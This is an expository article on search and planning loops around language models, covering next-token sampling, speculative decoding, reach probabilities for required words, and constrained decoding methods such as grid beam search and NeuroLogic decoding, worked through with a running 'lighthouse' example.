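# Search and planning loops around language models

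## The next-token loop and the search loop

A language model takes a piece of text and returns only a probability for every small unit of text that could come next. Producing a sentence or an essay requires a second program, called the outer loop, which calls the model, makes a choice based on the output, and calls the model again.

The usual outer loop picks one token, appends it and repeats until the text ends. Another kind generates several continuations, scores them and keeps those closest to an outcome its designer wants, such as a valid proof, software that passes its tests, or a line of verse that ends on a given word. Computer scientists call this search, and often call it planning when the program looks ahead before choosing a step. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) traces one form of search, the reordering of a list of candidate outputs,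 to early work on parsing and speech recognition. Search has drawn recent interest because it can improve a model's answers by using more computation when the model is used, without changing the model. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey centred on this benefit.

### What the model computes

The units are tokens, and the full set of them is the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as examples. A common word such as "is" often has its own token, and the vocabulary also includes single characters, so tokens can spell any word. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. One special token marks the end of a text. The prefix is the text so far, including the prompt. A continuation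 is any text that follows a prefix, whether or not it is finished.

For a given prefix the model computes one raw number per token, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The chain rule of probability then gives a probability for any whole continuation. For a prompt x and a continuation made of the tokens y₁ to y_T:

```
P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)
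```

If the model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.2 after the prompt "The ship left the", and then gives the full stop 0.5 once "harbour" is appended, the continuation "harbour." has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Every possible finished text gets a probability this way, with the end token's probability as the last factor.

Nobody can write out the full list of products, though. *SpecInfer* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model family with a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token continuations. Any outer loop is a way to get a text from a distribution too large to list.

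### The next-token loop

The standard program fits in six lines:

```
text ← prompt
repeat
    p ← model(text)              one probability per token
    t ← pick(p, temperature)     greedy choice or a random draw
    text ← text + t
until t is the end token, or text reaches the length limit
```

Systems differ only in how `pick` chooses the next token. Greedy choice takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which a setting called the temperature, τ, can sharpen or flatten. The program divides the model's raw numbers by τ before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. Two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at τ = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice. At τ = 1, the loop produces each whole text with the probability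 that the chain rule assigns to it.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, point out that all these settings, along with the common rules that cut off unlikely tokens, are equivalent to a random draw from an adjusted next-token distribution. For greedy choice, the adjusted distribution puts all the probability on one token.

The adjustment happens one token at a time, so greedy choice can miss a more probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most probable second token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy choice takes A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although a text that starts with B has probability 0.36. The program has already fixed the first token when it calls the model for the second.

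So the loop holds a single text, never compares two whole continuations, and has no instruction for removing a token. Its six lines also don't specify an outcome. If a prompt asks for a poem that ends on "harbour", the model's probabilities may shift a great deal, but the program stops at the end token whether or not the word has appeared. Miao and colleagues' statement that the generation of each token "does not consider future tokens" is accurate about the program. Whether computation inside the model prepares for later tokens is a separate, empirical question.

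Reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer, normally still use the next-token loop. Krishnamurthy treats this step-by-step working as a product of the same token-by-token mechanism. The model generates the working as part of the continuation, then generates the answer with the working in its prefix. It may write that the last step was wrong, or compare two approaches, but a failed attempt stays in the prefix and affects every later prediction. Wei and colleagues see this reliance on a single trajectory as a limit on recovery from early errors. A written correction provides some of the benefit of deleting the failed attempt, but it uses extra tokens.

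### The search loop

A search loop adds the missing pieces:

```
kept ← {prompt}
repeat
    candidates ← propose(model, kept)
    scores ← score(candidates, target)
    kept ← select(candidates, scores)
until a candidate is good enough, or the budget runs out
return commit(kept)
```

`propose` uses the model to generate several continuations of each current text. A continuation can be a single token, a sentence, a proof step or a complete answer. Continuations longer than one token usually come from an ordinary next-token loop with the temperature above zero, because greedy decoding would return the same continuation on every call.

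`score` assigns a number to each candidate. This number is whatever the program can compute in place of the target, which is the outcome the search selects for. For some targets the two are the same, as when the target is the presence of a word and the program checks for that word. For an unfinished text, the score has to be a forecast. Welleck and colleagues describe value functions, which estimate whether a partial solution will turn out correct.

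`select` keeps some candidates and drops the others along with all their tokens, which is how a search loop takes tokens back. `commit` settles on a text and outputs it. Some programs commit once, at the end, and others commit after every sentence or step. The program can abandon any candidate before it commits, but it can't change the committed text afterwards.

Welleck and colleagues open their survey with a small program of this kind. Given a theorem, it prompts a model five times to prove it by contradiction and five times to prove it by induction. It then puts the ten attempts into a new prompt that asks for the best proof, and returns the model's output. The first ten calls propose proofs, the eleventh scores them and selects one, and the program's last line commits to the result. The program runs only one round, and each of the eleven calls can run a plain next-token loop.

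The score in such a program guides work on only one problem and leaves the model unchanged. Wei and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a reward changes the model's parameters and so affects how it behaves on later problems too.

### Generators and the programs that call them

Welleck and colleagues divide the field's methods in a related way, into generators and meta-generators. A generator takes an input, a model and some settings, and produces a probability distribution over output texts. The next-token loop at a fixed temperature is a generator. A meta-generator is a program that calls generators as subroutines. It also turns an input into text, so it is itself a generator that another program can call. The calling program can treat the generator as a black box, so it often works through a commercial interface that returns text without probabilities.

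This distinction is close to the one between the two loops, but not identical. One of the survey's examples chains three calls, which outline a story, fill in its sections, and revise the result to a required length. That is a meta-generator, but it never chooses between alternative versions. Some searches, meanwhile, extend several texts in parallel, one token at a time, using the model's probabilities directly, and the survey classifies these as token-level generation.

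More useful for telling loops apart is the survey's account of what a generator can aim at.

- It can maximise a score, and return the text for which the score v(y) is highest.
- It can sample from the model, with or without an adjustment such as temperature.
- It can sample from a target distribution q*, which the designer specifies. Often q* is the model's own distribution multiplied by a factor c(y) that favours some property of the text, and then rescaled: q*(y) ∝ p(y | x) × c(y).

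Maximising and sampling can produce very different texts even when the score is just the model's own probability. Welleck and colleagues illustrate this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but a sampler would almost certainly return a mixture of heads and tails.

Their example of a target distribution is text in JSON, a strict data format. A program draws texts from the model until one is valid JSON. This preserves the valid texts' probabilities relative to each other and reduces the probability of every other text to zero. Maximising would instead pick a single text. The choice between sampling and maximising changes which texts come out even when the target is a single word, and the mathematics of that case is short enough to work through in full.

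### Three cases at the edge

Speculative decoding has most of the outward features of search. Text generation with a large model is slow because each token needs its own run of the model, one after another. To speed this up, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one parallel run. (The literature calls the large model the "target model", which has nothing to do with the target of a search.)

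Leviathan and colleagues compare p, the large model's probability for a guessed token, with q, the draft model's. If q is no greater than p, the program keeps the guess. Otherwise it keeps the guess with probability p/q, and after a rejection it draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to add up to one. A given token then comes out with probability min(p, q) + max(0, p − q), which always equals p, so the draft model's quality affects only the speed. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, and the large model gives A 0.7 and B 0.3 while the draft model gives each 0.5. The program keeps every guess of A, which accounts for 0.5. It keeps 60% of the guesses of B, which accounts for 0.3, and replaces the remaining 0.2 with A. The totals are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the same as the large model's probabilities.

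Later versions resemble search even more closely because they propose, score and select guesses. SpecInfer, by Miao and colleagues, arranges the guesses in a tree, because the token that the large model samples is among the draft model's top five about 97% of the time, but is its top choice about 55% of the time. *Accelerating Speculative Decoding with Block Diffusion Draft Trees* (Ringel and Romano, 2026) chooses the branches with a best-first search under a fixed budget. *ValuSpec* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores every branch with a small model and prunes the weak ones before the large model checks the rest. The scores only determine which guesses the large model checks. ValuSpec still produces the same text as the large model's greedy decoding, and SpecInfer keeps the large model's distribution when it samples.

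If the scores were replaced with random numbers, a search loop would return different and usually worse texts. Exact speculative decoding, which has no search target, would still return texts from the same distribution, only more slowly.

Not every version of this method is exact. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a widely used shortcut that draws the replacement from p itself. In the example above, this would give A a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.7, pulling the output towards the draft model's probabilities. Nobody chose that outcome, so it hardly counts as a target either. *Beyond the Speculative Game* (2024) covers a looser rule that accepts any guess above a probability threshold, without the guarantee of matching p. Even the exact rule matches p only approximately on real hardware because of rounding, as *HybridSpec* (2026) notes.

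It is harder to tell from the outside whether an agent, a model whose outer loop lets it use tools, is running a search loop. In the simplest version that Welleck and colleagues describe, the model writes a marked calculation such as 4+4, and the program runs a calculator, adds the result to the prefix and resumes generation. With a web browser or code interpreter instead of the calculator, the same loop can carry out long tasks and respond to its own failures. The agent may have a goal in the ordinary sense, since the user's instruction is in the prompt, but it may never hold two alternatives at once. An agent that rewrites its code after a failed test and always continues with the latest version revises without selecting. If the program instead starts five agents on the same task and submits whichever code passes the most tests, it is running a search loop with whole agents as its proposers.

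A person who presses "regenerate" in a chat window until the answer is satisfactory is also running a search loop, by hand. The model proposes answers, the person scores them, and copying one into an email commits to it. Someone who holds every draft to the same standard and takes the first that passes is doing what the JSON program does, and gets a draw from the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable answers. Someone who collects five drafts and uses the best one is doing what engineers call best-of-N, with N equal to five. In both cases the chat service runs its ordinary next-token loop for every draft, so the search does not appear in its code. Welleck and colleagues note that the automatic version is not guaranteed to finish, and neither is the manual one. If the person is waiting for a word that the model almost never produces after that prompt, they may have to keep pressing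 the button for a very long time.

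## Three ways to aim at a word

The length of that wait depends on a single number, the reach probability R(s), which is the probability that the model produces the target when left to run from the prefix s.

For example, suppose a model continues the prompt "She followed the", and the target is a sentence of the form "She followed the ___ to the lighthouse". Suppose also that every word is one token, and that the model considers only three words for the blank and always writes "to the" after it.

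| First word | Probability of the word | Chance of "lighthouse" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| coast | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| ridge | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.052, which is the reach probability of the prompt. Once the model has written "coast", the reach probability is 0.20. It ends at 1 if the last word is "lighthouse" and at 0 if it is anything else. The same sum works from any unfinished prefix, where w stands for a possible next token and s + w for the prefix with that token added:

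```
R(s) = sum over all tokens w of  p(w | s) × R(s + w)
```

R depends on the outer loop as well as the model. These figures assume sampling at a temperature of 1. Greedy choice would produce "road" every time, and if any last word then has a probability above 1%, the loop never reaches the target and R is zero. R also depends on how the target is worded, since "the word appears somewhere", "the word appears before the full stop" and "the word first appears as the fourth token" have different probabilities.

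Suppose the ordinary loop writes the sentence repeatedly until it ends on "lighthouse". Each run succeeds with probability R = 0.052, so the average number of runs is 1/R, or about 19. If R were one in a million, the average would be a million runs. The actual number varies widely around the average. The chance of at least one success in N runs is 1 − (1 − R)^N, which passes one half at 13 runs and reaches 93% at 50. The 7% of users who still haven't succeeded after 50 runs should expect to need another 19.

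Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling, and the JSON program described earlier is an example of it. The procedure doesn't require knowing R, only a way to recognise the target.

### The rule for conditioning

A program that did know R could get the same texts without throwing any away. The probability that the next token is w and that the text then reaches the target is p(w | s) × R(s + w). Dividing by the total probability of reaching the target, R(s), gives the distribution of the next token among successful texts:

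```
p(w | s, target) = p(w | s) × R(s + w) / R(s)
```

The rule scales each token's probability in proportion to how much the token changes the chance of arriving. "Coast" raises that chance from 0.052 to 0.20, so its probability grows by a factor of 3.8, from 20% to 76.9%. "Road" cuts the chance to 0.01, so its probability falls from 70% to 13.5%. "Ridge" barely changes the chance, and its probability goes from 10% to 9.6%. At the last blank after "coast", the rule gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.20 × 1/0.20 = 1, so every run arrives.

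When the rule is applied at every step, the R on top of each fraction cancels the R at the bottom of the next, and only 1/R(prompt) remains. Conditioning therefore multiplies the probability of every successful text by 19.2 and reduces that of every other text to zero. The sentence with "coast" remains 5.7 times as probable as the sentence with "road".

Mathematicians call the rule a Doob h-transform, with h in place of R. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove it for texts that must fit a formal grammar, using the same short application of Bayes' rule. They call R the survival probability, while *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls it "expected future grammaticality". The rule doesn't depend on writing from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) applies it to masked diffusion models, which start from a text of blanks and fill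 them in over several steps. Each step's probabilities again shift towards states that are likely to lead to a valid text.

Some targets are a matter of degree, such as how positive a book review is. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) handles these by giving each finished text a non-negative score and replacing R with the expected score over all the ways the text could continue. If the score is 1 for texts that contain the word and 0 for the rest, the expected score is the reach probability again.

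### Forcing, conditioning and maximising

The way to end on "lighthouse" with the least computation is to run the ordinary loop up to the last blank and then write the word there, whatever probability the model gives it. This method, forcing, always produces the target word and takes only one run. But the loop chooses the first word without taking the target into account.

| First word | Forcing | Conditioning | Maximising |
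|---|---|---|---|
| road | 70% | 13.5% | 0% |
| coast | 20% | 76.9% | 100% |
| ridge | 10% | 9.6% | 0% |

Forcing the word changes how often the model writes each kind of sentence. Only 13.5% of the lighthouse sentences it writes without forcing describe going there by road, compared with 70% with forcing. No single output here shows the damage, because "She followed the road to the lighthouse" is a perfectly good sentence. The damage is easier to see in a longer text, where the forced word can land at the end of a paragraph that was leading to something else.

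Masking, a more careful version of forcing, is common in software that makes models write in a fixed format. At each step the program removes every token that would make a valid text impossible, then samples from the rest. Masking doesn't help in the lighthouse example. All three first words can still lead to "lighthouse", so the mask removes nothing at the first blank and everything except "lighthouse" at the last, which gives exactly the same results as the forcing column.

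Alpay and Senturk give an even smaller example, in which the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. It has a 10% chance of stopping after an initial "a" and a 1% chance of writing "a" after an initial "b". Masking produces "ba" 40% of the time, while conditioning produces it about 6% of the time (0.004 out of 0.064).

Alpay and Senturk also prove that masking matches conditioning at a given step if and only if every allowed token has the same reach probability. When the two differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most the logarithm of the largest reach probability among the allowed tokens divided by the smallest. For the lighthouse that ratio is 20, so the bound is 3.0, while the actual divergence is 0.89. The bound is too loose to show how bad a particular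 case is. They use it to derive a limit on the share of probability that sits on the wrong tokens, but that limit passes 100% once the ratio is above about 7.4. The true share in the lighthouse example is 57%. The theorem is more useful as a guide to when masking is safe. A model that writes JSON fluently can probably finish a valid file after almost any allowed token, so masking should do little harm there. Requiring a rare word at the end of a sentence is a much worse case.

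Maximising means choosing the token with the highest reach probability. In the example, it always picks "coast", although nearly one in ten of the model's own sentences containing "lighthouse" use "ridge" instead. That may be fine for someone who needs one good sentence. Maximising becomes a problem when the target is only that the word appears somewhere and the program may choose any token in the vocabulary. Writing "lighthouse" straight after the prompt then has a reach probability of 1, compared with 0.20 for "coast", so the program produces "She followed the lighthouse".

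Conditioning still works with the looser target. Suppose the model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.0005 at the first blank, and the probability of "road" falls by the same amount. The weight of "lighthouse" is then 0.0005 × 1, against 0.040 for "coast", so just under 1% of the conditioned texts begin with a woman following a lighthouse. The factor p(w | s) keeps the text fluent. A program that maximises lacks this factor unless its designer adds it, for instance by having the program choose the word with the highest value of p(w | s) × R(s + w). The program then goes back to "coast", though it still writes "coast" every time.

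A single formula connects these instructions. It gives each first word a weight of p(w | s) × R(s + w)^β, then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the example, β = 0 gives the forcing column, β = 1 gives conditioning, and the result approaches maximising as β grows. At β = 2, "coast" already has 96.2%, "ridge" 3.0% and "road" 0.8%. A designer can raise β to favour the target over faithfulness to the model, but when R is only an estimate, a large β also magnifies its errors.

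The same choice comes up with other kinds of generator, such as diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise step by step. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) steers these models towards samples with a high reward. It argues for modelling the distribution of samples that meet a condition, such as having a high reward, instead of only maximising the reward.

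### Why the reach probability is hard to compute

The example was easy because the model had only three words to choose from. A real model chooses from a whole vocabulary at every step. In "She followed the coast to the lighthouse", "lighthouse" is the fourth token after the prompt, and the three before it are unknown.

Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, study questions of this kind. They call the position at which a token first appears its hitting time, so "what is the probability that 'lighthouse' first appears at step K?" is a hitting-time query. An exact answer has to add up the probability of every path that avoids the word for K − 1 steps and then produces it. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of paths is

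```
(V − 1)^(K − 1)
```

The language model was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. There are 50,256 paths for the second token after the prompt, which is manageable, but 2.5 billion for the third and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for the fourth. At a million model calls a second, the calculation would take four years for the fourth token and 200,000 years for the fifth.

Other questions about a word reduce to hitting times. For example, a writer who wants "lighthouse" to appear before the sentence ends needs the probability that the word comes before a full stop. Boyd and colleagues write this as the probability that the word first appears at step 1 with no full stop before it, plus the same probability for step 2, and so on. The sum is infinite, so in practice they cut it off after some number of steps, which gives a lower bound.

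The calculation is easier for simpler models such as Markov chains, where the next token depends only on the current one. Any two paths that end on the same token then have the same probabilities for what follows, so a program can merge them and keep one running total per token. The number of operations grows as K × V², which for four steps and GPT-2's vocabulary is around 10 billion, a manageable number for a computer. This shortcut fails for a language model because the next token depends on the whole prefix. "She followed the coast to the" and "She followed the road to the" end in the same two words, yet "lighthouse" is twenty times as likely after one as after the other. Merging them would lose information that the calculation needs. Boyd and colleagues note that such queries are NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a fast exact method and most computer scientists doubt that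 one exists.

*LatticeBridge* (2026) shows where the shortcut fails. The natural way to compute R is to work backwards from the end of the text, where R is 1 or 0. One step earlier, R is an average of those values, and so on back to the prompt. This requires a table with an entry for every situation the program could be in. Each situation combines how much of the constraint the text has met so far, which has a limited number of values, with the model's internal state, which is a list of real numbers that vary continuously. Nobody can write out a table that covers every such state. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) describes a way round this problem, which is to run the backward calculation on a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model that stands in for the language model, and use the result as an approximation.

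### Estimating it instead

The plain estimate of R, the share of successful runs, is correct on average but noisy. Estimating the lighthouse's 0.052 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 1,800 runs, and rarer targets take more. In a comparison by Boyd and colleagues on four smaller models, plain sampling kept returning an estimate of exactly zero because it never hit the target, even when they gave it far more computation.

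Their main alternative is a form of importance sampling, in which a program draws texts from a convenient distribution and uses weights to correct for how it differs from the model's own. Here, the program forces the target token to appear for the first time at step K. At each earlier step, it removes the target from the model's distribution and rescales the other probabilities, and at step K it allows only the target. Each run takes K model calls. The weight of a run is the product, over all the steps, of the total probability that the allowed tokens had before rescaling. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the target first appears at step K.

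In the lighthouse example, the program removes nothing in the early steps, so a run's weight is just the probability that the model gave to "lighthouse" before the program forced it. The weight is 0.01 for a run through "road", 0.20 for "coast" and 0.05 for "ridge". "Road" appears in 70% of runs, "coast" in 20% and "ridge" in 10%, so the average weight is 0.052. The variance per run falls from 0.049 for plain runs, which record only a hit or a miss, to 0.0056 for forced runs, which record the word's probability. About 210 forced runs therefore give an estimate as precise as 1,800 plain runs.

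The weights can also correct how often each forced text is picked. Suppose we have ten forced sentences, seven with "road", two with "coast" and one with "ridge", and pick one at random in proportion to its weight. The total weight is 0.07 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.52, so the chance of getting a "road" sentence is 0.07/0.52, or 13.5%, the same as under conditioning. A real batch of ten won't match the model's proportions so neatly, and the result is only approximate for any finite batch. Zhao and colleagues start from this procedure and use sequential Monte Carlo to make the same kind of selection among unfinished texts.

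The best distribution to draw from would be the conditioned one, because every weight would then equal R and a single run would give the exact answer. But Boyd and colleagues point out that this is circular, since constructing the conditioned distribution requires the probability that the program is trying to estimate.

Their second method is beam search, which extends several texts at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the texts it finds gives a lower bound on the answer, since the missing texts could only raise the total. If beam search kept one text in the lighthouse example, it would keep "road" and give 0.007, missing 87% of the true value, because it ranks the first words by their own probability, which has little to do with whether they lead to the target word. If it kept two, it would also keep "coast" and give 0.047. Boyd and colleagues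 tried a version that keeps enough texts to cover a chosen share of the forcing distribution. This guarantees a limit on the error, but the number of texts grew exponentially with K, and they left it out of their main results.

The hybrid method adds up the probabilities of the texts that beam search finds and uses importance sampling for the rest. If the beam holds only "road", the program counts its 0.007 exactly and samples between "coast" and "ridge". The variance per run drops again, from 0.0056 to 0.00045. Boyd and colleagues show in an appendix that this reduction isn't guaranteed, though it held on average in their experiments. They compared the methods on models of Amazon reviews, phone app use, online course activity and Shakespeare's text, which was modeled letter by letter. The models had between 29 and 98 possible tokens, and each method used the same number of model calls. The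 hybrid had the lowest error on all four models, at every distance from 3 to 11 steps.

The GPT-2 experiments were limited to 100 prefixes and didn't include the hybrid. The median error, as a percentage of the true probability, was as follows.

| Step K | Importance sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 51% |
| 4 | 13% | 82% |
| 5 | 14% | 94% |

Beam search does badly because GPT-2 spreads its probability over an enormous number of paths, and no beam of practical size holds enough of them. Among the smaller models, beam search stayed competitive only on the phone app model, which is much more predictable. Where Boyd and colleagues couldn't compute the exact answer, they used a much longer run of importance sampling as the ground truth. That estimator is unbiased, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the figures mainly measure how quickly importance sampling converges.

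They also report that importance sampling on GPT-2 had a sixth of the variance of plain sampling, for the same computation, when estimating when a sentence will end. The test used openings such as "Once upon a" and "Where is" and looked up to 30 steps ahead. (The drop from 82% to 13% in the table is also a factor of about six, but it compares error against beam search.) *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024), which repeats the result, adds that the probability of ending after one token is close to zero, because grammar nearly always requires at least one more word. Sentence endings are common, though. For a related query on the smaller models, about which token will appear exactly K steps ahead, the advantage over plain sampling shrank as K grew. Forcing the last token corrects only that step and doesn't help choose the many tokens before it.

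More recent work gets a much larger gain for words and phrases. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, take texts that GPT-2 has already sampled and compute, at every position, the probability that a given phrase would have come next. Each text then provides hundreds of small pieces of evidence about the phrase, even if the phrase never appears in it. They tested 7,647 phrases of one to six words, with 4,000 sampled texts for each estimate. Their main comparison covered only 3,700 phrases, roughly the easier half, because the estimates for the rest were too uncertain. For half of those 3,700, the method matched plain sampling with at most 1.3% of the computation. For phrases of seven or more tokens, plain sampling produced no occurrences in four million texts, while the new method gave an estimate for every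 phrase.

Re and colleagues estimate how often a phrase occurs, which for rare phrases is close to the probability that it occurs at least once. They also have to account for something the lighthouse example ignored, that a model can spell the same word with different sequences of tokens. They compute the look-ahead for the standard spelling and count the others only when they appear in a sampled text.

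The same paper proves that a perfect estimator exists in principle. For a yes-or-no target, it would have zero variance because it would use the true reach probability at every prefix. But those probabilities are what we are trying to estimate, so in practice they have to be approximated. The next few token probabilities give a very good approximation when the target is a phrase, but not when it depends on the whole text, such as a story's readability score falling in a given range. For that case, Re and colleagues trained simple predictors to estimate the outcome from the unfinished story, which reduced the variance by about 12% compared with an existing importance-sampling method.

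## Methods that bring a text to a required word

Requiring a word is harder than banning one. To ban a word, the program sets the probabilities of any tokens that would complete it to zero at each step and rescales the rest. No single token breaks a requirement to include a word. If the required word is "lighthouse", a text that begins "She followed the road" can still include it later, so the program can't detect a failure until the text ends.

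*NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) sorts rules that ban or require a word by whether their current state can still change. Once the word appears, a requirement is permanently met and a ban is permanently broken, so the program can immediately drop any text that breaks a ban. Until then, the ban counts as satisfied and the requirement as unsatisfied, but either can change. The program can therefore enforce a ban just by blocking tokens, but it has to steer the text toward a required word.

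Blocking a word also distorts the rest of the text less than requiring one. In the lighthouse example, the chance of avoiding "lighthouse" is 99% after "road", 80% after "coast" and 95% after "ridge". If the program bans the word by masking, it writes "coast" 20% of the time, compared with 16.9% under exact conditioning. When the word was required, the corresponding figures were 20% and 76.9%.

A program needs some estimate of the reach probability to do better than masking. The first method below makes no such estimate.

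### Sorting candidates by the words they contain

Ordinary beam search keeps the most probable unfinished texts, so it tends to drop a text that has just used a rare required word. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) protects these texts by keeping a separate beam for each number of required tokens already used, so each text is ranked only against others with the same number.

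At each step, the beam for texts with three required tokens receives texts that already had three and gained an ordinary token, and texts that had two and gained a required one. If a text is partway through a required phrase, the program must finish the phrase before adding anything else. It returns the most probable finished text from the beam for texts with every required token. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of required tokens, because each one adds a beam.

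Hokamp and Liu tested this on machine translation, with a simulated user who supplied up to three missing words at a time. After three rounds, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 18.4 to 43.9 for German, from 28.1 to 45.5 for French and from 15.4 to 35.9 for Portuguese. The simulated user took the words from the human translation used for scoring, so some of this gain was guaranteed. In a fairer test, an automatically built glossary of software terms added about 2 points for German and French and almost 14 for Portuguese, where the model's training text was probably very different from software manuals.

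*Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) reduces the computation by dividing a single beam of fixed size among the groups. Neither version separates texts by which words they still need, so a text that has used "water" and still needs "javelin" competes directly with one that has used "javelin" and still needs "water". The first usually ranks higher because "water" is more common, and the program has to fit "javelin" in later.

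Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, correct for this by subtracting an estimated cost for the missing words:

```
score = ln P(text so far) − sum over missing words of  −ln (average probability of the word)
```

Suppose a text must contain both "water" and "javelin". One candidate has only "water" and a log-probability of −12, and another has only "javelin" and a log-probability of −15. If the average probabilities are 0.01 for "water" and 0.0001 for "javelin", missing "water" lowers a text's score by 4.6 and missing "javelin" lowers it by 9.2. The candidate with "javelin" therefore ranks first, at −19.6 against −21.2. The averages come from the model's predictions on earlier texts with a similar prompt.

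They compared this "fair" version with the original and with a much more thorough method, which keeps a separate beam for every possible set of words already used. For five one-token words, that means 32 beams instead of 6. Each program had to write a one-sentence story containing five random words that the prompt didn't mention. The table gives averages over 1,000 sets of words, using TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

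| Method | Correlation between a word's frequency and its position | Average negative log-probability of the text | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid beam search | −0.10 | 60.8 | 21 |
| Fair grid beam search | 0.03 (not significant) | 60.5 | 22 |
| Separate beam for every set of words | 0.02 (not significant) | 58.4 | 47 |

The original method has a weak tendency to put common words first. The correction removes this bias and takes almost no extra time, but it closes only about a seventh of the gap in probability between the original and the thorough method. With a larger model and words that belong together, the bias was stronger (−0.28, which the correction reduced to −0.06), and the corrected texts were typically at least 2.7 times as probable as the uncorrected ones. A word's average probability is still a crude forecast because it ignores what the text so far is about.

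### Favouring related words

Directed Beam Search, by Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2020), in *Directed Beam Search*, pulls the text towards the right subject. It uses GloVe, a published table that gives each word a list of numbers such that words with similar meanings have similar lists. Before the softmax, the program adds a bonus to the model's raw number for each token:

```
bonus = λ × max(0, similarity to the required word)²
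```

(The printed formula has "min" instead of "max", but the text describes the version above.) The best setting in their tests was λ = 20. A token with a similarity of 0.5 then gets a bonus of 5, which multiplies its odds against an unrelated token by about 150. The required word has a similarity of 1 to itself, so if it is a single token, its odds go up by a factor of nearly 500 million, which is close to forcing the word.

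To limit the damage, the program writes several alternative segments of a few tokens each and keeps the one with the lowest score. The score is 1 if the word appears once and 2 if it is missing or appears twice, plus a thousandth of the segment's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model. The finished texts in the main tests had an average perplexity below 20, which would add only about 0.02, so fluency mostly matters when segments are otherwise tied.

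Using GPT-2 with five-token segments and five random keywords, the program included an average of 86% of the keywords within 90 tokens. Ten-token segments raised the best figure to 93% but made the text less fluent. The program takes the keywords in order and accepts any word with the same stem, so "A mouthful of spit echoed around the room" counts as including "mouth".

Similarity of meaning is also a poor guide to which words should lead up to the required word. When the target is "lighthouse", "harbour" gets a bonus, but "to the", which could come directly before "lighthouse", gets little or none.

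### Looking a few tokens ahead

NeuroLogic decoding, the method in the paper by Lu, West and colleagues, accepts any logical combination of required and banned words, such as "either 'beef' or 'steak', but not 'beans'". At each step it goes through three stages:

1. It drops candidates that have permanently broken a rule, along with those that rank too low on probability or on the number of rules satisfied.
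2. It groups the remaining candidates by which requirements they have permanently met, so that "water" and "javelin" no longer compete in the same group.
3. It takes the best candidates from each group in turn until it has filled one beam of fixed size.

Within a group, a text gets partial credit for starting a required phrase. For example, "The boy climbs an apple" ends with the first word of "apple tree".

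CommonGen is a benchmark in which a model must write an everyday sentence using a few given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". After training on the task, GPT-2 included 82.2% of the words with ordinary beam search and 97.7% with NeuroLogic. Without that training, NeuroLogic raised the figure from 8.3% to 96.0%. However, NeuroLogic still credited a text only for words that the text had already finished or started.

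*NeuroLogic A★esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) adds a forecast of whether a missing required word is likely to appear soon. The name refers to A-star, a search algorithm that ranks a partial path by its length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. In the simplest version, the program extends each candidate by a few tokens, choosing the most probable token each time. At each position, it records the probability that the model gives to a missing word. It then multiplies the logarithm of the highest such probability by a constant and adds the result to the candidate's score. In the paper's example, "summer" is more probable than "winter" as the next word, but the program prefers "winter" because the missing word "snow" is more probable after it.

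In the lighthouse example this forecast is exact, because the model always writes "to the" after the first word. With the constant set to 1, the program would rank the three words by their probability times their reach probability and choose "coast". In a real text, a greedy continuation is one of billions of possible paths, and the forecast gets less accurate with distance. On CommonGen, looking further ahead improved results up to about five to seven tokens, after which they declined.

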